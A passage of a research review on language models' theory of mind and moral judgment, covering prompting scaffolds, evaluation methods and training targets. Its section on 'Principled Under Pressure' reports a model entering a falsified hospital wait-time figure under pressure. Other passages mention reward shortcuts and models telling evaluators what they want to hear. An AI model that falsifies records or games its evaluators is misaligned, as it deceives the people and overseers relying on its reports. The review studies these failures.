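*SymbolicToM*, introduced in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), uses a program to track characters' beliefs. It represents a story as a set of graphs that link people, objects and places by relations such as "is in". One graph records the facts, and the others record beliefs. For n characters and m levels of nesting, there are nᵐ belief graphs. At two levels, Grace and Ben need four: two for what each of them believes, and two for what each thinks the other believes.

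When the program reaches the sentence in which Ben refills the jar, it does the following:

1. A language model states the result: "The poison is in the jar."
2. The program adds this to the graph of facts and looks for witnesses, meaning everyone whom the graph connects to the jar. Only Ben is in the kitchen.
3. Another model flags "The sugar is in the jar" as a contradiction, and the program deletes it from the facts.
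4. The program makes the same changes to Ben's graph. It leaves Grace's graph alone, along with each person's view of the other's beliefs.

To find out what Grace thinks at this point, the program selects her graph and gives the language model only the story sentences in it, followed by the question "What is in the jar?"

This raised the accuracy of GPT-3-davinci on ToMi by 38 points, to 92%. That score measures the whole system. The language model only had to answer a factual question about a shortened story, so the result is poor evidence about whether GPT-3 itself can track beliefs.

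The program's rules can also be wrong. Sclar and colleagues assume that someone who enters a room learns everything the graph of facts records about it. Taken literally, this rule would add the poison to Grace's graph when she came back into the kitchen, as though she could see into the jar and recognize the poison. A verdict based on that graph would treat her accident as murder.

### Choosing the first words of the answer

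SimToM and SymbolicToM suit stories in which something changes while a character is away. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to work also for intentions, desires and emotions in ordinary conversations. It keeps the whole story in the prompt and starts the model's answer with a fixed sentence, which in this case would be "Let's put ourselves in Grace's shoes". The model then continues from there.

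They compared this with putting the same sentence in the prompt as an instruction, and with making the answer begin "Let's think step by step". The table gives average accuracy on four-option questions.

| Model and material | Question alone | "Shoes" as an instruction | "Shoes" as first words | "Step by step" as first words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, conversations | 54.9% | 51.6% | 67.5% | 64.0% |
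| Llama 3 8B, stories | 49.2% | 46.0% | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| Mistral 7B, conversations | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.6% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B, stories | 49.3% | 50.5% | 52.1% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, conversations | 81.4% | 82.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, stories | 66.0% | 67.6% | 68.0% | 61.3% |

The opening helped Llama 3 8B a great deal, although the step-by-step opening also produced most of the gain on conversations. The other two models gained only two or three points. Shinoda and colleagues could not test the fixed opening on OpenAI's models because OpenAI did not let users set the first words of an answer. When they gave GPT-4o mini the sentence as an instruction, it made little difference on conversations and lowered accuracy on stories from 60.2% to 56.3%.

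Two results make this scaffold more promising for moral judgment. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on intentions rose from about 56% to 69% in conversations and 71% in stories. On questions about what one person thinks another believes or feels, its accuracy rose by about 18 points whether the first person was right or wrong, so the gain did not come just from assuming mistakes more often. The scaffold depended on using the character's name. When the prompt said "others' shoes" instead, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on conversations fell from 62.8% to 29.4%, close to guessing.

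### Recovering the explicit-to-applied gap

The simplest way to help the model is to remind it of its own earlier answer, as Gu and colleagues did with the SimpleToM stories. In Grace's case, the tester would repeat the model's answer about whether she knew of the poison before asking about blame. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues used the same stories to compare this reminder with other kinds of help for three open models.

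One of these was an answered example. Before each question, the model saw another question about what someone would do, with the correct answer, from the same family of stories. The researchers also used such examples for *test-time training*, which briefly adjusts the model itself. They attached a small set of extra weights to the top quarter of the model's layers and trained them for three steps on the answered example. The model then answered the new question, and the researchers reset the weights. Training reduced this quantity:

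loss = −log [exp(s_correct) / Σ exp(s_c)]

Here s_c is the log probability that the model gives to option c, and the sum covers all the options. If the log probability is −2 for the correct option and −1 for the wrong one, the fraction is about 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. As training makes the correct option more probable relative to the other, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0.

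The table gives accuracy on predicting the character's behavior, then on judging whether it was reasonable.

| Help | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 / 74.0 | 28.9 / 26.2 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| "Think step by step" | 46.6 / 74.4 | 32.7 / 38.3 | 71.8 / 8.0 |
| Reminder | 62.0 / 85.4 | 63.2 / 34.0 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Answered example | 60.5 / 45.4 | 66.0 / 14.0 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
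| Test-time training | 55.0 / 74.5 | 37.1 / 26.4 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and training | 66.4 / 86.4 | 69.7 / 33.7 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B already answered 99.4% of the questions about awareness correctly but only 28.9% of those about behavior, so it had plenty of room to improve at using the first answer to reach the second. A reminder raised its accuracy on behavior to 63.2%, and adding test-time training raised it to 69.7% (95% confidence interval 67.3% to 72.3%). Its accuracy on judgment improved much less.

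The answered example raised Llama's accuracy on behavior to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgment from 26.2% to 14.0%. Qwen's accuracy on judgment fell further, from 74.0% to 45.4%. The example always concerned behavior, so it may have taught these models how to answer that kind of question without teaching them to consider what the person knew. Llama's average over all three kinds of question rose from 51.5% to 59.8%, so an overall score would not have revealed the drop in judgment accuracy. GPT-oss-20B improved on judgment with an example, but only to 26.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

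The step-by-step row is not a fair test of reasoning, because Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options immediately after the prompt. The models had no chance to write out any steps.

### What recovery shows about latent ability

Saxena and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. A model might lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction, or it might have the ability but not use it without help. A reminder gives the best evidence for the second explanation, because it contains only the model's own answer. If Llama can predict Mary's behavior once it has been reminded that she doesn't know about the mold, it can reason from her mental state to her behavior.

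Answered examples and test-time training give the model new information, so any gain could come from what it has just learned. Saxena and colleagues checked this on three further benchmarks. Hi-ToM asks about beliefs nested up to four deep, OpenToM about attitudes and multistep inferences, and DynToM about mental states that change over five scenes. The answered examples were about the same story as the question in one condition and about different stories in the other.

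| Model and benchmark | No examples | Same story | Other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hi-ToM | 41.4% | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Hi-ToM | 40.7% | 60.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenToM | 42.5% | 56.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, OpenToM | 40.5% | 60.4% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DynToM | 19.7% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DynToM | 35.7% | 39.9% | 39.2% |

Llama's 19-point gain on Hi-ToM almost disappeared when the examples came from other stories, so much of the help must have come from facts about the particular story, such as where a character thought an object was. On DynToM, most of the gain remained, so the model probably learned something more general about the task from the examples there.

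The gain from test-time training also seems to have come from training on the answers. On Hi-ToM, test-time training raised Llama's accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4%, but training the same weights on the text of the stories, without answers, left it at 41.4%.

SimpleToM has no true-belief controls, so even the success there could mean only that the help made models favor answers that fit an unaware character. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that examples from other families of stories don't rule this out.

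Failure after help doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, either. On DynToM, the researchers gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene. Overall accuracy was still only 42.2% for Qwen, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. These models had trouble using mental states they didn't have to infer, but another prompt might have worked better.

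The choice of prompt mattered. Saxena and colleagues turned SymbolicToM into a pair of prompts in which the model writes its own belief tracker. On Hi-ToM, this raised Llama's accuracy from 41.4% to 47.5% but lowered GPT-oss-20B's from 32.6% to 25.7%. Their version of SimToM made little difference to Llama and slightly lowered the other two models' scores. It also kept the full story in the second prompt, although leaving it out seems to be what made the original work.

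### Prompts for moral questions

Most moral scaffolds direct the model to consider harms, benefits and principles, and give less attention to beliefs. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) studies when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. Its 148 cases involve cutting in line, interfering with someone's property, and cannonballing into a summer camp's pool. They vary in whether breaking the rule defeats its purpose, who benefits and who suffers. About 88% of people would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order first, but only 5% would let a traveler skip a line because their flight leaves in three hours.

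Their prompt, MoralCoT, leads InstructGPT through reasoning of this kind before it answers. It beat the best existing model they tested by 6.2 points on F1, a score that penalizes both missed exceptions and exceptions wrongly allowed. Since the cases depend mainly on people's interests, the gain does not show that MoralCoT would help a model take account of Grace's false belief.

Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, came closer to asking about intentions. Their task presents two short scenarios, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and in the suburbs, and asks whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in each. The model goes through five steps:

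1. It poses counterfactual questions about the scenarios.
2. It answers them and points out moral conflicts.
3. It summarizes whether the narrator did something wrong, and why.
4. It chooses the best of several summaries.
5. It answers the original question.

In one scenario, the narrator cut many children's hair. The model generated questions about the reason and about whether the children were happy with the result. These questions bring in the narrator's motive and the views of the people affected.

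The table shows the accuracy of Flan-PaLM 540B. The first figure in each pair is for a single answer, and the second is for the majority vote of five answers.

| Prompt | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 57.1 / 54.0 | 68.0 / 64.3 |
| Step by step | 53.2 / 50.0 | 75.3 / 78.6 |
| Counterfactual questions | 66.2 / 66.3 | 72.7 / 80.5 |

Without examples, the step-by-step instruction lowered the score by about four points, while counterfactual questions scored 9 to 16 points higher than the other two prompts. With five examples, step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal, and counterfactual questions did better only when a majority vote decided the answer. Ma and colleagues tested one model on one task, and both are now old.

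Counterfactual questions also carry a risk. If a story doesn't state Grace's motive, the model may imagine a kind reason for what she did and then base its judgment on that reason. Models already tend to read a whistleblower's motives charitably, and these questions could make the error worse.

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) compared prompts on 12 open models and four sets of moral questions. Asking for reasons before the answer raised accuracy by 3.6 points over asking for the answer alone. A prompt that combined a psychological theory of basic values with care ethics, which emphasizes empathy and duties to people close to us, gained 3.7 points, so the theories added almost nothing to the request for reasons. "First-principles" reasoning, in which the model starts from basic definitions and premises, gained 7.3 points.

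These gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the last two prompts by trying many alternatives on two of the models with the same four sets of questions. Their paper is also inconsistent about which models benefit more. Its introduction reports larger gains for small and medium-sized models, but its later analysis reports them for big ones.

Another of their prompts tells the model to consider how each action would affect everyone involved. In the initial trial on two models, it did about as well as step-by-step reasoning. Like Ma's counterfactual questions, it directs the model to the people affected, but how an action affects someone is different from what that person knows or wants. None of these three studies measured whether a scaffold changed the intent effect.

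### Telling help from giving away the answer

A sensible way to have the model judge Grace is to ask it in a separate session what each person knew and was trying to do, then give it the full story with its own answer and ask for a verdict. The final prompt then includes the friend's death, which SimToM would filter out, and no correct answers supplied by the tester. If the model gets Grace's belief wrong, SimToM's filter may help with the first question. The examples in a few-shot prompt need to come from unrelated stories, and some should feature people who knew what they were doing.

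Anyone who wants to know how a model treats ordinary users should also report its results without a scaffold.

The most important control is a version in which Grace watches through a window as Ben refills the jar. The same scaffold should now lead the model to blame her severely. If the model is still lenient, the scaffold has suggested the lenient answer instead of helping the model use Grace's belief. A second control replaces the scaffold with an equally long question about something irrelevant, such as the color of the jar. If that question helps just as much, attention to Grace's mind did not cause the improvement.

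A scaffold can also make a model more lenient toward everyone. In these invented blame ratings, from 1 to 7, two scaffolds have the same effect on the accident:

| Version | No scaffold | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Accidental harm | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Attempted harm | 3.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Intended harm | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| **Intent effect** | **1.5** | **3.75** | **1.0** |
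| **Outcome effect** | **3.5** | **1.25** | **2.5** |

Scaffold A makes the model give more weight to intention, whereas Scaffold B lowers every rating, including the one for murder, and reduces the effect of intent. The two would seem to work equally well in a test that included only accidents.

### Whether reasoning models still gain

The step-by-step instruction probably adds little to a reasoning model, which already writes out its steps. A reminder might still help, since even GPT-5 had a large gap on SimpleToM. But Gu and colleagues tested their hints only on non-reasoning models, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 predate reasoning models. GPT-oss-20B is a reasoning model, but Saxena and colleagues scored it without letting it reason.

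In the inspection game, GPT-5 did well without the prompt that GPT-4.1 needed, so newer models may need some scaffolds less. But scaffolds could also make a reasoning model worse. o3-mini tended to attribute false beliefs to characters who know the facts, and directing a model's attention to what Grace might have missed could strengthen that tendency. A test would catch this mistake only if it included the version in which Grace watches Ben.

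## Judging moral competence and deciding what to train

A scaffold changes a model's judgment only while it is in the prompt. A developer who wants a lasting improvement has to train the model, which means first deciding what a good moral judge does and how to recognize one.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence. They distinguish it from moral *performance*, which means giving morally acceptable answers for whatever reason. A model that excuses Grace because her story resembles many others about accidents performs well, but it is competent only if it excuses her because she thought the powder was sugar.

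As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, a model may be reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The roadmap calls the difficulty of telling these apart the *facsimile problem*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, models have in effect memorized the moral questions that experts have written, along with the published commentary. Imitation works when new cases resemble old ones, but someone who uses a model to help allocate organs for transplant will eventually meet a case that doesn't. Haas and colleagues therefore think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well in widespread use.

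They want testers to write new questions that catch a model answering from familiar patterns. One of their examples involves an odd family relationship created by artificial insemination. Testers should also repeat each scenario in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply. They should also add and remove details, both morally relevant and irrelevant. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference.

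Tests of belief and intention fit in here, because what Grace believes is one of the details that should change the verdict. Applied to her accident, the proposals might look like this:

| Change to the test | Should her blame change? | What a wrong response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The label says "toxic" instead of "sugar" | Yes, a lot | The model does not infer or use her belief |
| Someone has warned her that the jars get mixed up | Yes, somewhat | It ignores what she should have known |
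| She visits on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No | It responds to irrelevant details |
| The question offers options instead of asking for a short reply | No | Its verdict depends on the format |

Passing would show that the model responds to the right details in these stories. But a model trained on thousands of such swaps might learn to imitate that pattern too, so evidence that a belief inside the model affects the verdict would still be useful.

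No test can remove disagreement about the right verdict. Norms vary between cultures, and Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If a model excuses Grace in one session and condemns her for carelessness in the next, it may have identified her belief correctly both times and applied different standards.

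### Noticing what matters in a messy story

Short test stories may also make moral judgment too easy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information to sort through. The rest used neat cases in which almost every detail mattered. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

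Grace's story has this fault. It mentions a chemical plant, a white powder, a label and little else. In a real witness statement, the label might be one detail among fifty. The statement might also leave out what Grace believed, and then the best response could be to ask. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

*Beyond Verdicts* contains no experiments, but its three authors had already run two with other colleagues, reported in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). In the first, six models and members of the public analyzed 12 published moral stories, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. The second used 12 new stories with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail, and 586 people compared the answers.

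The researchers turned these comparisons into a score β for each model, with the public's answers at zero. The chance that someone prefers the model's answer to a person's is then:

P = e^β / (1 + e^β)

The table applies this formula to whether the model or people better identified the morally relevant features. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from people.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
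|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Four models beat people on the published stories, but none did on the new ones, and three did worse than people. The researchers picked the best of several human answers for each story, which gave people an advantage, but they did this in both experiments. The irrelevant details may not be the only cause of the change, because the models could have trained on the published stories and the two sets also differed in content. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public.

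A follow-up with newer models had more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. The researchers then added an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat and had the models list the features again. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. Average cosine similarity between the two lists was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

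This method compares a model with itself, so it needs no human judges, but it cannot show whether the list was good. A model that omitted Grace's belief both times would look perfectly stable. Kilov and colleagues accept that a model could also pass by producing the same generic list for every case. The 2025 and 2026 results can therefore both be right, even setting aside the newer models.

Low scores can also result from how testers ask the question. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used a benchmark in which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.9% when it wrote free analyses, but when it wrote its own checklists instead, they captured 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' checklists. The model could apparently identify many considerations that it left out of its analyses, which resembles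 the explicit-to-applied gap.

Even Llama 3.2 3B's checklists captured 81.2%, although the same model correctly recognized a character's ignorance only 62.1% of the time on SimpleToM. Listing considerations that might matter seems easier than working out what a particular person knew.

### Stating what a test measures

Researchers often name a narrow test after a broad ability. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to test designers not stating which theory of the ability they rely on. Psychologists commonly divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, which concerns beliefs, knowledge and intentions, and an affective part, which concerns emotions. False-belief tests cover only the cognitive part, so a perfect score on the Sally story is no evidence that a model understands how Grace would feel on learning what she had done.

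Their remedy is a short card with four entries to accompany each evaluation. For the four-version test of blame, it could read:

| Entry | Four-version test |
|---|---|
| Theory | People assign blame by weighing an agent's beliefs and desires against the outcome |
| Components tested | Using a stated belief; weighing intention against outcome |
| Task and scoring | Blame ratings from 1 to 7 in separate sessions; intent effect and outcome effect |
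| Inference and limits | Supports claims about stories that state the belief; does not test inferring beliefs, understanding emotions or acting on a judgment |

A card like this would stop a developer from citing a large intent effect as proof of general moral competence. The theory in the first row could still be wrong, and Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues accept that two researchers may fill in the same card differently. They support their case for the cards with argument and worked examples.

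### What theory of mind does not supply

A model could identify exactly what Grace believed and still lack a norm for deciding whether her mistake was careless, such as a duty to check any powder found in a chemical plant. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that researchers have focused on which values models hold and neglected whether models can work out what those values require in practice.

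The model also needs to decide how much an innocent belief counts when someone has died. Many of the children in the Boston museum knew that the boy had not meant to break the mirror but still wanted to punish him. Sauter and Schirmer made a model's moral judgments more or less sensitive to context by steering its activations. They suggest that a legal assistant may need less of this sensitivity than a personal one, but their method does not determine the right amount for either.

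Concern for the victim is separate from both understanding minds and weighing intentions. A swindler may understand people's hopes and fears very well and use that understanding to rob them. The psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin gave intention plenty of weight and judged accidents leniently, which Young and colleagues attributed to a weaker reaction to the victim's suffering.

A model that reaches a good judgment may not act on it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this with 248 scenarios in *Principled Under Pressure*. In one, Dana works in the office of a hospital whose average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. When asked what Dana should do, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered that she should report the true figure, but when told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20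 of 32 attempts.

OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. It could reason before judging but had to choose its action by replying with a single letter, which might explain some of the contradictions. But the model contradicted itself less often in matched scenarios that used the same response formats without the pressure, so the pressure itself had an effect.

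Post-training seems to determine whether the problem appears. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its own judgment under pressure, but Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same pretrained model, showed no detectable tendency to do so. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B (with reasoning off) showed none either. These are all small models, so frontier models may behave differently.

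Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 closer to their own judgments, but Reblitz-Richardson found that this reasoning mainly moved models toward whatever rule the scenario stated. When obeying a written approval rule would harm someone absent, reasoning still pushed OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward the rule. In Llama-3.1, the effect was only about a seventh as large as in the main scenarios.

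### Three training targets

A developer could reward the model for verdicts that people approve of, train it on written norms with stated excuses, or train it to treat people as having beliefs and goals. No published experiment seems to have compared these three approaches on accidental harm, so the table contains only predictions.

| Training target | Likely response to Grace's accident | Main risk |
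|---|---|---|
| Approved verdicts | Excuses her if the training data included similar accidents | Learns to respond to "by accident", or to the outcome alone |
| Norms with excuses | Excuses her if it finds that she did not know and had no duty to check | Gets her belief wrong, or meets an excuse nobody wrote down |
| Beliefs and goals | Infers that she meant to add sugar, and expects her to call for help | Has no basis for deciding how much to blame her |

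**Approved verdicts** are fairly cheap to collect, and they reflect norms that nobody has written down, such as how carefully people should check a jar. Delphi is a well-known system trained on such verdicts to predict people's moral judgments. Kilov and colleagues accept that it models common intuitions effectively, but they compare such systems to a program that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions and so copies the common mistake of thinking that division always makes numbers smaller. Similarly, a model trained on human verdicts could copy people's bias against political opponents.

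The mix of training stories also matters. If 90% of them are neutral acts or intended harms, a model can earn 90% of the reward by blaming people whenever someone gets hurt, regardless of what anyone believed. With equal numbers of all four versions, it would earn only 50%. Balancing the versions is an obvious precaution, though a model could still learn a shortcut based on wording. Current post-training already seems to make models' judgments of intention depend more on whether a side effect is harmful.

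Snoswell and colleagues propose rewarding models for good moral reasoning as well as good verdicts. Because checking an argument is easier than producing one, they would train a verifier to recognize sound reasoning and use it to train other models. A weakness of this proposal is that the verifier might reward a model for writing that Grace thought the powder was sugar even if that sentence had no effect on the verdict. None of the 69 papers in their survey tested whether a model's justification was the real basis of its verdict.

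Written norms have the advantage that people can read, criticize and change them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment both train models with written principles or policies, though mainly to govern the assistant's own behavior. A norm for accidents might be "Do not blame someone for a harm that she neither expected nor should have expected." A second norm could condemn failed attempts, which a developer might overlook if they collected only verdicts on actual harms.

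The model still needs theory of mind to apply the first norm, and it needs a standard of care to decide what Grace should have expected. Short rules also leave a lot out. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, even a fixed rule given the correct labels for all five dimensions matched the experts on fewer than half of the questions about blame. The results on the approval rule suggest that a model may also follow a norm in a case where the norm does harm. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed moral rules more closely and responded less to context than older ones. More training on rules could strengthen that tendency.

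**Modeling beliefs and goals** follows what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what it should, given its beliefs and goals. In training, the model would predict what story characters think and do next, both when they are mistaken and when they know the facts. For example, Grace should call an ambulance if she did harm by mistake, but she might wash the cup if she meant to kill. The argument for training this skill is that it would cover accidents, failed attempts and situations that no rule mentions. DeepMind's ToMnet, from 2018, learned to predict simple simulated agents from their past behavior, including agents with false beliefs, but it did not make moral judgments.

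Predicting what people will do does not by itself give a model norms or concern for the victim. The stance also assumes that people are rational, so it is a poor guide to someone who forgets to read a label. A model that is better at inferring what people want might also be better at telling its evaluators what they want to hear, which would make the facsimile problem worse. No experiment discussed here tests this last objection.

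The three targets can be combined. A model could learn from matched stories how to infer beliefs, from written norms what the standard of care is, and from human verdicts how much each consideration counts. This approach is plausible, but it works only if training on beliefs carries over to moral verdicts.

### Whether training on belief stories generalizes

The evidence so far on training models in theory of mind is discouraging. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarangi and Salam rewarded small models for correct answers on several theory-of-mind datasets. The models improved on the kinds of story they had trained on but not on unfamiliar kinds. Longer training made them better at exploiting patterns in the training data, and sometimes worse elsewhere. Larger models might generalize better.

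Saxena and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B at test time for three steps on one example about what an unaware character would do. The model then predicted behavior better but hardly improved at judging whether the behavior was reasonable. This is only a hint about moral verdicts, because so little training cannot show that longer training would fail too.

A better experiment would train copies of one open model on each target, using the same number of stories, and then ask every copy to assign blame in new stories where it has to infer the belief. The stories should include failed attempts and deliberate harms, so that a copy that has only become more lenient isn't mistaken for a competent one. If training on beliefs improves answers about what Grace thought but leaves the intent effect unchanged, the developer will have to train the model separately to use beliefs in moral judgment.
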